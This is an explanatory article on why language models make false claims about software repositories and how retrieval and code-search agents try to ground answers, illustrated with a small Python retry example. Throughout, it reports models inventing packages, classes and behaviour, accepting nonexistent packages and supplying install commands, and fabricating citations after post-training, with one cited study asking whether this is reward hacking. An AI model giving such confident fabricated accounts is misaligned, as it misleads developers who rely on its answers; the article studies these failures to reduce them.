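# Hallucination in code question answering: what retrieval and repeated verification can and cannot prevent

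## What counts as a fabricated answer about code?

In code question answering, a language model hallucinates when it makes false statements about a software project in reply to a developer's question. It may name a function that doesn't exist in the project, or name a real function and misdescribe what it does. Developers routinely ask such questions. Searching for answers was the most common use of AI in the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026, *RubberDuckBench*).

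A repository is all the files in a software project at one point in its history. Identifiers are the names in its code, such as those of functions, classes, parameters and files. An answer about a repository consists of claims, which are statements that can be true or false of those files.

The assistant runs on a language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens given the text so far, and the software picks one without checking the text against the repository. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a large repository does not fit. For code outside the window, the model can draw only on what it learned in training.

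An answer is fabricated if the model made up at least one of its claims about the code. Researchers call this hallucination, but they define the word in several conflicting ways.

### An example repository

A small invented project in Python makes the distinctions concrete. Its file `net/fetch.py` defines a function that downloads a web page:

```
 1  import http.client
 2  from urllib.parse import urlsplit
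 3
 4  def fetch(url, attempts=3):
 5      parts = urlsplit(url)
 6      for attempt in range(attempts):
 7          try:
 8              conn = http.client.HTTPConnection(parts.netloc, timeout=10)
 9              conn.request("GET", parts.path or "/")
10              return conn.getresponse().read()
11          except TimeoutError:
12              if attempt == attempts - 1:
13                  raise
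```

The loop contacts the server up to three times. It goes on to another attempt only after a `TimeoutError`, which Python raises when the server takes too long. Any other error ends the function at once. A scheduled job in `jobs/sync.py` puts a second loop around `fetch`:

```
 1  import time
 2
 3  from net.fetch import fetch
 4
 5  def sync(url, rounds=5):
 6      for _ in range(rounds):
 7          try:
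 8              return fetch(url)
 9          except ConnectionError:
10              time.sleep(30)
11      return None
```

The project also has a README, the introductory document in most repositories. According to this README, which dates from an earlier version, `fetch` "retries on any network error".

A developer asks whether `fetch` retries when a server refuses the connection. In Python, a refused connection raises `ConnectionRefusedError`, which is a kind of `ConnectionError`, not `TimeoutError`. Line 11 of `net/fetch.py` does not catch it, so `fetch` fails on the first attempt and the true answer is no. The sync job does try again, because line 9 of `jobs/sync.py` catches the error and the loop calls `fetch` once more.

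### Kinds of unsupported claim

Suppose the assistant replies that `fetch` does retry, making up to three attempts and retrying on every network error. It adds that `fetch` logs each failure, that a `RetryPolicy` class sets the wait between attempts, and that the code is at lines 30–34 of `net/fetch.py`. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces three categories of unsupported claim to label the faulty passages in answers in a benchmark for automatic checkers.

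`RetryPolicy` is a fabricated reference because the repository contains no such class. Invented methods, attributes, arguments and document sections are also fabricated references. The claim that `fetch` retries on every network error is a contradiction because it conflicts with the condition on line 11. Contradictions also include wrong values and wrong logic. The claim about logging is an unsupported addition because nothing in the code supports it. These last two errors are both false behaviour claims, since they name real code but misstate what it does. A reader can refute the contradiction by pointing to line 11, but refuting the logging claim requires reading the function and whatever it calls and finding no logging.

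The line numbers are a false location because the file exists but ends at line 13. An answer can also give a false location for a correct conclusion. For example, it might correctly state that `fetch` does not retry refused connections but cite lines 4–6, which exist but are unrelated to which errors the function catches. The three-way division has no separate category for false locations, although Kovács and colleagues include misreported line references among the errors they plant in summaries of tool output.

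A claim can be true of the repository but unsupported by the code the assistant has seen, such as a claim that the sync job retries when the assistant has seen only `net/fetch.py`. Kovács and colleagues encountered this problem while building their benchmark. Correct answers mentioned helper functions and library calls that were outside the supplied excerpt, and a checker could not have distinguished them from invented ones. The researchers therefore added the missing definitions, taken from the same historical version of each repository, and the signatures of the outside library functions.

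They also label the smallest faulty piece rather than the whole answer. In the call `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, only `set_active_device` is invented. The assistant's reply about `fetch` is also partly correct, since the part about three attempts is true. A checker's precision is the share of the claims it flags that are false, and its recall is the share of all false claims that it flags. A checker that looked up only names and line numbers would flag `RetryPolicy` and lines 30–34, so its precision would be 100%. It would miss the claims about network errors and logging, so its recall would be 50%.

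### Omissions, old truths and errors of reasoning

An answer saying that `fetch` retries only on timeouts is true but incomplete if it leaves out the sync job. Mohammed and colleagues use rubrics that list what a correct answer must and must not contain, and these penalise such omissions less than false information. For one question, about two ways of reading an entry from a table in C++, an answer loses one point for not saying whether the two differ and two points for denying that they do. An incomplete answer becomes false when it adds a general claim that the omitted fact contradicts, such as that nothing in the project retries a refused connection.

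An answer that repeats the README is harder to classify. Suppose `fetch` once caught every network error, and a developer later narrowed line 11. The assistant's answer is then outdated but based on a real document. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, defines hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, so repeating outdated information from either source is an error but not a hallucination. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, counts version errors as hallucinations, including a call to `torch.compile()` in a PyTorch release older than 2.0, which does not have that function.

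*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces disputes of this kind to things that evaluators leave unstated. It argues that every evaluation should name its reference world (the source of truth), the part of that world the model can see, and a conflict policy for sources that disagree. A truth function then marks each claim true, false or unknown, and an answer contains a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is false. In the example, the README's sentence is true only if the conflict policy ranks documentation above code. For a question about what a function does, the code has to take precedence, because Python runs the code and not the README.

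The truth function determines whether an answer is false, but not whether the model made it up, because it returns the same result for a copied sentence and an invented one. Liu and colleagues distinguish hallucination from planning errors, in which a model understands its surroundings correctly but chooses a poor action. This distinction works well for an agent clicking through a web page. It helps less with questions about code, because the answer itself describes the surroundings and almost any mistake in it is a false claim.

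The literature disagrees most about whether errors of reasoning count as hallucination. An assistant might read `net/fetch.py` without inventing anything and still report that `fetch` retries three times after a timeout. It retries twice, because `attempts=3` allows three calls and the initial call is not a retry. The existing definitions concern generated code, so applying them to a sentence takes some interpretation, but they clearly differ on this case.

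*CodeHalu* (2024) has the broadest definition. It counts plausible-looking code that "cannot execute as expected or fails to meet specified requirements", and treats errors as a subset of hallucinations. By that standard the miscounted retries qualify. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, require an explicit conflict with the user's request, the surrounding code or real-world knowledge, and they exclude faults that can be found only by reasoning. They illustrate this with two failed programs for a number sequence whose description gives 3 as the value at position 1. One program sets that value to 1, which they count as a hallucination. The other has the right value but tries to read a later element before computing it, which they class as a logic error. They restrict the term this way because an outsider sees only the output, and an obvious conflict is more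 likely to come from a failure to retain or recall the facts than from a slip in reasoning.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, propose asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it is grounded in. A loop that runs one step too far could be repaired this way, so it is an ordinary error. Importing a module that does not exist is a hallucination, because no debugging can create the module. They concede that the case is borderline when a model picks a real function that is wrong for the purpose. They call it an error if the function could meet the need under some reading, and a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function lacks. Applied to prose answers, this last rule would count nearly every error as a hallucination, even the miscounted retries, since that answer claims behaviour that `fetch` lacks.

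Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) take a narrow view in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, looking for code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed. `RetryPolicy` fits that description, but the false claim about network errors does not. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write about coding agents, which are models that search, read and run code with tools over many steps. They consider an agent to be hallucinating when it works from a fabricated requirement or assumption about its environment, whether or not a later check catches the fabrication. By this definition, `RetryPolicy` is still a hallucination even if a checker deletes it before the developer sees the answer.

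The choice of definition changes the measured rate. Mohammed and colleagues count "incorrect or fabricated information" together, so their figures include reasoning errors that Liu, Liu and colleagues would leave out. There is a good argument for the broader count in a study of answers, because a developer can establish that a claim is false by opening the files but can only infer that the model made it up.

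### Why false behaviour is harder to notice than an invented name

The programmer Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that invented methods do little harm in generated code, because the code fails as soon as someone runs it. He adds that prose gets no such automatic check. An answer about a repository is prose, but a developer can still easily test a doubtful name in it, such as `RetryPolicy`, by searching for it and finding nothing. The false claim that `fetch` retries on every network error is harder to catch, because every name in it is real. A search finds the function, its `attempts` parameter, its loop and a README sentence that supports the claim. To see the mistake, the developer has to read line 11 and know how Python's error types relate to one another.

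Methods that analyse or execute generated code cannot be applied to a comment in natural language. *HalluJudge* (2026), a paper on automated code review, gives the example of a comment that warns of SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers insert commands into a database query, when the change under review does not touch any query. Dasu and colleagues rank hallucinations by the earliest stage at which a programmer's tools would catch them. Hallucinations in which the code compiles and runs but a comment or explanation is false fall at the severe end. These made up 43% of the hallucinations in their experiment, but the experiment gave 17 openly available models requests that were impossible to satisfy, so the share may not carry over to everyday questions.

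In *ETF*, Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024) had Java experts examine model-written summaries of code, and treated whether a named item exists separately from whether its description is accurate. In one summary, the model described a method called `getJobID` as connecting to a database and looking up a job's number. The method exists and the description suits its name, but the method only takes a job name and returns -1. Checking descriptions by hand is slow, and during the initial annotation the experts needed an average of 30 minutes or more per summary, often because they had to search documentation online.

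Descriptions of behaviour may also be wrong somewhat more often than statements of simple fact. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) sorted the statements that Anthropic's Claude made while building a 21,000-line program by how one would verify them. Statements of a single fact, such as a count or whether an item was present, were accurate 94.3% of the time, while explanations of how existing code works were accurate 91.1% of the time. The gap is small, the margins of error overlap slightly, and the data come from one project.

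People often miss false information in answers about code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, a user study by Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023), participants missed the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions 39% of the time. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Assertions are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. Each programmer saw short functions paired with assertions and judged whether each assertion was correct. One function returned the sorted elements that two lists share, without repeats. Its false assertion looked right but failed whenever the first list contained a shared element twice.

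The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately and 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. The functions were small and fully visible on the screen, which is easier than working in a repository, where the relevant line may be in another file. Plain-language explanations did not improve the programmers' judgements overall. They were less likely to judge accurately with poor explanations than with good ones, but poor explanations raised their average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation.

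## Why do language models invent names and behaviour?

A language model produces text that its training makes likely, and a likely statement about a repository can be false. Most evidence on how this happens comes from generated code, especially the names of packages, the bundles of reusable code that developers install from a public registry. Researchers can check whether a package exists by looking up its name in the registry.

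*LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find the causes in realistic projects. The researchers gave six models 230 tasks from Python repositories and collected ten solutions per task from each. The models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and five others with 350 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), were weak by current standards. Conflicts with the task's requirements made up 43.5% of the hallucinations. The rest conflicted with facts about libraries and other background knowledge, or with the project itself. The researchers proposed four causes: poor training data, misreading of the request, missing knowledge and too little awareness of the rest of the repository. They inferred these from finished code, which can suggest a cause but cannot isolate it. The last cause has some further support, because all six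 models improved when given similar code from the repository.

### Names built from familiar parts

Programmers form identifiers by joining a few common words in predictable ways, so a model can assemble a plausible name for something that does not exist. Take the invented `RetryPolicy` class. In the example repository, `fetch` tries again immediately, with no wait between attempts. Suppose the assistant has nonetheless begun a sentence with "The wait between attempts comes from the". It might continue as follows (the probabilities are made up):

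1. The conversation is about retrying, so the model assigns 50% to the token `Retry` and less to `Backoff` and `delay`. The software picks `Retry`.
2. Names such as `RetryPolicy`, `RetryConfig` and `RetryStrategy` are common in public code. The model assigns 40% to `Policy`, and the software picks it.
3. Capitalised names in Python usually belong to classes, so "class" is a likely next word.
4. Descriptions of such classes usually mention a maximum number of attempts and a growing delay, so the answer goes on to describe both.

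Each step predicts well how similar text continues, but no step checks the finished name against the repository. `RetryPolicy` is a real class in other software, including Microsoft's Azure libraries for Python. The sentence was also false before the model reached the name, because it implied a wait, and no class name could correct that.

These errors can compound. Gao and colleagues list exposure bias among the causes of hallucination in code. A model learns to continue text from its training data, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. Once an invented name such as `RetryPolicy` appears in the answer, the model continues from it as it would from any other text.

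Invented package names fit this account. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common, and 54 of these were one edit away from the name of a registered package. Some of these near matches are due to chance, since the two registries hold about five million names. In the programming language Go, a package's name is usually a web address. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the GitHub addresses that models generated were hallucinated. In these, the models got the site and format right but invented the repository.

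Missing knowledge only partly explains why models invent names. In an example from *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B recommended Python packages for working with tools from ECMWF, a weather-forecasting centre, and listed the real packages `cffi` and `iris` alongside the nonexistent `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`. The model had some relevant knowledge but did not reliably distinguish real names from plausible invented ones.

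It is harder to show that a model assembled a particular name. Churilov suggests that models overextend naming conventions, but also that they learn wrong names from tutorials that refer to packages informally. Either could explain why five models invented the same name.

### Rare and private code

Model memory is what a model learned in training and can state without being shown the source. It normally doesn't include a company's private repository. Among public code, a model may have seen a famous library thousands of times and a small project only once.

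Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why rare facts cause errors even if the training data contain no mistakes. They analyse base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. Their proof compares writing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that cannot tell valid statements from errors will also generate errors, at a rate of roughly twice its rate of misjudgement or more:

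error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The term δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training data, and it is usually small for base models.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least about the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. This rate estimates how much the model has not seen at all, because a sample with many one-off items has probably missed many others. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound subtracts 2/364 for the number of wrong dates, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a sample of N examples, and δ. With a billion examples, the first two terms lower the bound from 20% to about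 19%.

Some facts about code are arbitrary, like birthdays. Nothing in the name `fetch` implies that the function is in `net/fetch.py` or that its definition starts on line 4. Other facts are easier to guess, such as a default of 3 for `attempts`, which is a common choice. The theorem therefore applies better to arbitrary details than to conventional names. It does not directly cover a private repository, whose facts never appear in training.

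Experiments generally show that rarity matters. On CloudAPIBench, a test of calls to cloud services, models were much less reliable with rarely used interfaces. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight small models and found the highest rates of invented packages in Rust (63.1% for one model) and Ruby (53.9% for another). Both languages have less public code than Python, but their naming conventions also differ, so this result only suggests that rarity is the cause.

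Memorizing more packages does not solve the problem, because a package that never existed leaves no trace in the training data and can look just like a rare real one. Dasu and colleagues gave the 17 models impossible requests and compared the results by model size. When a request was theoretically impossible, such as one that violated a known mathematical limit, models with at most 7 billion parameters hallucinated 84% of the time and those with at least 80 billion 32%. For nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages, the rate fell only from 100% in the smaller models to 85% in the larger ones.

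### Mixed versions of a library

Libraries change, and training data contain code written for many versions, often with no version given. For example, the Python library urllib3 renamed the `method_whitelist` parameter of its `Retry` class to `allowed_methods`, then removed the old name in version 2.0. A model that has learned both names may give the old one in an answer about a project that uses version 2.0. The answer can look well informed because the old name was once correct.

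There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) builds coding tasks around functions that a library added or changed after a chosen release, then keeps only the tasks that the tested model fails without extra information. This isolates gaps in the model's memory, but it cannot measure how common they are because it excludes the tasks the model passes. Churilov found that models suggested at least 23 package names that had once hosted malware and that the registries had since removed. Outdated memory could explain this, but attackers choose plausible names, so the models may have invented the same names independently.

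### Behaviour inferred from a name

A model can describe a function from its name and from what similar functions usually do. Many download functions with an `attempts` parameter retry on any network error. An assistant that predicts this behaviour for `fetch` will be wrong, even though the prediction would hold in many other projects, because line 11 catches only timeouts. Similarly, the summary of `getJobID` that Maharaj and colleagues examined matched the method's name but not its code.

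Dasu and colleagues found that in 18% of the hallucinations about plausible but nonexistent software, the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it.

A proper test would give a function a misleading name and check whether the model follows the name or the code. *TypeProbe* (2026) does this for types (the kinds of data variables hold), testing whether models follow formal type rules when a variable's name suggests a different type. A type is a much simpler property than the conditions under which a function retries.

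One result suggests that models do not always fall back on the familiar pattern. Dasu and colleagues altered classic programming problems so that the textbook solution was wrong, for example by asking for the largest sum of an even number of consecutive elements. Models hallucinated on just 5% of these requests. But the requests stated the change, whereas in a repository the unusual detail may be a single line that the question does not mention. The evidence that models infer behaviour from names therefore consists mostly of individual examples.

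### Questions that assume something false

A developer who has seen `RetryPolicy` in an earlier answer might assume the class exists and ask how to change its delay. Even if it doesn't exist, the model is likely to explain how rather than correct the developer, because most written questions about code mention real things. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls a hallucination induced if the prompt names the nonexistent package, and natural if the model introduces the name itself.

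Dasu and colleagues tested induced hallucinations with requests that named nonexistent packages for npm, the JavaScript registry. The models accepted the false names 94% of the time. For example, 16 of the 17 models accepted `dotenv-vault-lite`, and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip for it. In Churilov's experiment, where the requests came from programming questions and did not plant false names, only 1.7–2.9% of the JavaScript packages that models mentioned were invented. The two studies used different models and units, but the gap is very large.

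The models accepted misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time. They hallucinated in response to 64% of requests worded as routine work for internal documentation, compared with about 43% of those worded as questions from a learner or a casual enquirer. The 95% interval for this gap was 8 to 34 percentage points, and because each wording was used with different requests, the gap may partly reflect the requests themselves. The request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the model explained 15%.

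The evidence for this explanation is stronger than for the others because the researchers planted the false assumption and compared the results with matched requests that had real solutions. The models answered 95% of the matched requests correctly. However, they were writing code from memory, whereas an assistant with access to the repository could search for `RetryPolicy` before answering.

### Signals of whether a model recognises a name

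If a model could tell that a name was unfamiliar, it could abstain by declining to answer or saying that it had no evidence. Researchers have found internal signals that seem to help models do this. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into components that people can often interpret. They studied two small Gemma 2 models and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

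The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some components were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. One component for unknown entities was active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and on an invented player called Wilson Brown.

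When the researchers then strengthened the unknown-entity component in the smaller Gemma model, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening this component could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity component made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly across all the questions. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

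In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. Any user's question activates components associated with being unable to answer. They are on by default.
2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, activates components for known entities.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" components, and the model gives an answer.
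4. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin's, does not suppress them, and the model says it cannot find a record of him.

The model guesses instead of refusing when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he did not write. Components for known entities were weakly active and suppressed the refusal. When the Anthropic researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. They caution that they needed large interventions for such effects and have found only part of the mechanism. For instance, activating the components for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

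The same failure could occur with code. A model might recognise `fetch` because it is a very common function name, yet have no information about this project's `fetch` function. This is a hypothesis, because both studies mainly concern people and general facts.

The closest tests on code measure different outcomes, such as whether generated code is correct. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of a model with 4 billion parameters, taken just before it began writing code for 444 programming tasks. The classifier predicted whether the code would be correct with an AUC of 0.881. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing would give 0.5. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. *Structured but Silent* (2026) also cites Healy and colleagues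 (2026), who found that hidden states indicated the risk of hallucination when a model was choosing which tool to use.

Signs of uncertainty that researchers can detect in a model do not necessarily change its answer. In 19% of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues recorded, the model warned that the request might be impossible or the software might not exist, then wrote the code anyway.

### The incentive to guess

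Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests encourage models to guess. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* for answering and 0 for abstaining, so guessing scores better on average whenever *p* is above 0.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" always scores 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows this expected score.

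| Threshold | Penalty for an error | 30% confident | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, which scores a model's repairs to real software by whether they pass tests.

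The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only which behaviour earns the best score. It does not show that developers' training methods reward guessing in the same way, or that this reward causes the inventions seen in practice. Some evidence suggests that training can encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and training on their ratings can pass this preference on to models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) in which further training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, although the comparison covered only two pairs of models.

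*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination results from the model's architecture, which has no mechanism for detecting missing information, rather than from incentives. In its experiments, an external "oracle" decided when the model could answer, and false answers disappeared. But an oracle that allows only correct answers would remove errors whatever their cause, so this result does not count against the incentives explanation. The recognition signals that Ferrando and colleagues found also suggest that models can detect some gaps in their knowledge. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, since a system could answer a fixed list of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

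*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the incentive account on citations to court cases and to scientific and medical papers. The study compared base models with versions that had received post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a model into an assistant. Across 900 questions, fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. The effect of explicitly asking for citations was also 47.8 percentage points larger in post-trained models. A separate request for a longer answer did not account for the difference.

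Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but this did not happen. Instruction-following could explain the other results, because a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply citations when asked. Naboulsi concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven, and that testing it would require changing the reward during training. The finding may also matter for code assistants that must cite files and line numbers, although the study did not test them.

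Giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that if the search finds nothing conclusive and the scoring gives no credit for saying so, a guess still has the higher expected score.

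## How does retrieval find the code an answer should rest on?

A model without access to a repository has to answer from model memory. Retrieval grounding is the usual remedy. Software finds relevant code or documents and gives them to the model so that its answer rests on them. This should prevent fabrication through a chain of four steps, and each step can fail:

1. A search finds the code that settles the question. It may instead return text that only resembles the question, or miss part of the code.
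2. The software puts that code in the context window. It may leave some out for lack of space.
3. The model copies names and conditions from the code. It may still fall back on model memory.
4. The names and behaviour in the answer match the repository. They will not match if the model misreads the code or the retrieved copy is out of date.

In the example repository, a full answer about refused connections needs both `net/fetch.py`, where `fetch` gives up, and `jobs/sync.py`, where the sync job calls it again. An indexed pipeline prepares the whole repository in advance, so each question needs only a quick lookup.

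### Cutting files into chunks

The pipeline first cuts each file into chunks, which it stores and retrieves as units. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of lines. A cut after line 8 of `net/fetch.py` would leave the name `fetch` in one chunk and `except TimeoutError` in the other. A search for `fetch` could then return the chunk with the name but miss the condition that answers the question.

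Splitting the file by syntax avoids this problem. A parser such as tree-sitter turns the file into a syntax tree in which every function and class is a branch, and the pipeline stores each branch as a chunk, so lines 4–13 of `net/fetch.py` stay together. A method stored this way can still be separated from the rest of its class, which may hold settings the method depends on.

Syntax-based chunks do not always work better. Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared function-sized chunks with overlapping 500-line windows in *SWE-QA*, a benchmark of questions about repositories. The windows scored higher with all six models, by 0.2 to 5.7 points out of 100. They also supplied about twice as much text, 6,302 tokens per question against 3,042, so the extra text may explain the difference. The comparison is harder to interpret because both pipelines retrieved ten chunks, and ten 500-line windows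 would normally contain far more than 6,302 tokens.

### Scoring chunks by words and by meaning

Most keyword search uses a formula called BM25. It scores a chunk *d* for a question *q* by adding up a value for each word *t* in the question:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl))

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |d| is the chunk's length and avgdl is the average length of all chunks. The constants k₁ and b are often set to 1.2 and 0.75. With these values and a chunk of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its weight by 1, two by 1.375 and ten by about 1.96. The multiplier always stays below 2.2, so repeating a word soon adds little. A longer chunk gets a smaller multiplier for the same count.

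The weight IDF(t) is higher for rare words:

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the word. Among 100 chunks, a word found in two of them has a weight of 3.70, and a word found in 60 has a weight of 0.51.

BM25 works well for identifiers, because a developer who types `fetch` wants exactly that name. It fails when the question and the code use different words. For example, the developer may ask about retrying, but the code of `fetch` implements it with a loop and a parameter called `attempts`, and never uses the word.

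Embedding models address this problem by turning each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The pipeline embeds every chunk in advance and embeds the question when it arrives. It then usually compares the question's vector with the chunks' vectors by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real vectors have many more numbers, such as 2,048 in the experiments by Peng and colleagues. Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search*, documentation for a popular AI code editor, gives the example of finding `middleware/session.ts` from a question about authentication, although the file doesn't contain the word "authentication".

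The text closest in meaning to a question is not always the most relevant. If the question is about retrying, a plain English description of retrying can be closer to it than the code that does the retrying.

### Combining the scores

A hybrid pipeline uses both methods. One common approach is a weighted sum:

combined score = w × keyword score + (1 − w) × similarity

BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, so the pipeline first rescales them, for example by dividing each by the highest. The table shows the calculation for the question "Does `fetch` retry when a server refuses the connection?", with w = 0.4 and made-up keyword scores, similarities and token counts.

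| Chunk | Keyword score | Rescaled | Similarity | Combined | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| README passage | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 400 |
| `fetch` in `net/fetch.py` | 2.4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 130 |
| `sync` in `jobs/sync.py` | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 70 |

For the README, the sum is 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.88. The outdated README comes first because its statement that `fetch` "retries on any network error" shares both words and meaning with the question. The sync job comes last because its code is about waiting and calling a function. Changing the weight cannot fix this, since the README scores highest on both measures and the sync job scores lowest on both.

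Reciprocal rank fusion avoids rescaling by using only the positions in each ranking. It adds up 1/(60 + rank) for each chunk across the lists, so the README gets 2/61, `fetch` 2/62 and `sync` 2/63, which leaves the order unchanged.

Combining methods helps more when they make different mistakes. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), which tests whether searches find the files a coding agent needs, found no single best method, but a simple hybrid that merged rankings from different methods beat the best individual method on three kinds of task. A search by meaning for `RetryPolicy` will return the nearest chunks even if none is relevant. The benchmark also included queries for which no file was relevant. Declining to return files when the top score was low made results worse at every cut-off tested, so it is hard to tell from the scores when a repository lacks an answer.

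### Following calls and filling the context

Text similarity doesn't capture that `sync` calls `fetch`, which is the most important connection here. While parsing, a pipeline can also record imports between files and calls between functions as a graph. It can then start from the best-scoring chunks and add their neighbours in the graph.

The pipeline can reach `jobs/sync.py` only by searching for the callers of `fetch`, because the code that `fetch` itself imports and calls is in Python's standard library, outside the repository. A widely used function may have hundreds of callers, so the pipeline has to limit how many it adds. A parser also can't detect some links, such as a call to a function whose name comes from a configuration file.

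Finally, the pipeline has to fit the chunks into a limited context. Suppose the limit is 550 tokens and the pipeline adds chunks in order of score. The README and `fetch` take 530, which leaves 20, and `sync` needs 70. Even if the pipeline has found `sync` through the graph, `sync` fits only if the pipeline reserves room for connected code or drops something else.

Leaving out the README would solve both problems, since `fetch` and `sync` together need only 200 tokens. But always excluding documentation would remove useful evidence for other questions. In tests by Peng and colleagues, models did best on questions about why developers had made a design choice, possibly because comments and documentation often state the reasons.

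### Agents that search as they go

A coding agent chooses its next search after reading the results of the last one. Its basic tool is often grep, which lists every line containing a given piece of text. On the example question, a successful run might go like this:

1. The agent searches for `def fetch` and finds `net/fetch.py`.
2. It opens the file and sees that line 11 catches only `TimeoutError`.
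3. It searches for `fetch(` to find code that calls the function.
4. It opens `jobs/sync.py`, sees the second loop and answers.

The agent reads whole functions in the current files, so it avoids bad cuts and outdated copies. But it may skip the third step because it already has a plausible answer after the second, and then it will miss the sync job, as the index did. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes this weakness of grep, which leaves calls, class inheritance and the paths of configuration values implicit in the text, so the agent has to rediscover them through repeated searches.

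An agent also has to guess what to search for. A developer who asks about "retrying" may need code that uses only the word `attempts`. If the agent searches for a common name in a large codebase, grep can return thousands of matches, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) warns that the agent then fills its context by opening files to find the right one. Anthropic recommends connecting its agent, Claude Code, to a language server, the program behind "go to definition" in code editors. A language server returns only references to the function in question, not to other functions with the same name.

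### Putting the whole repository in the context

A third option is to skip the search and give the model every file. No file can then be left out, and this is clearly the best choice for the three-file example.

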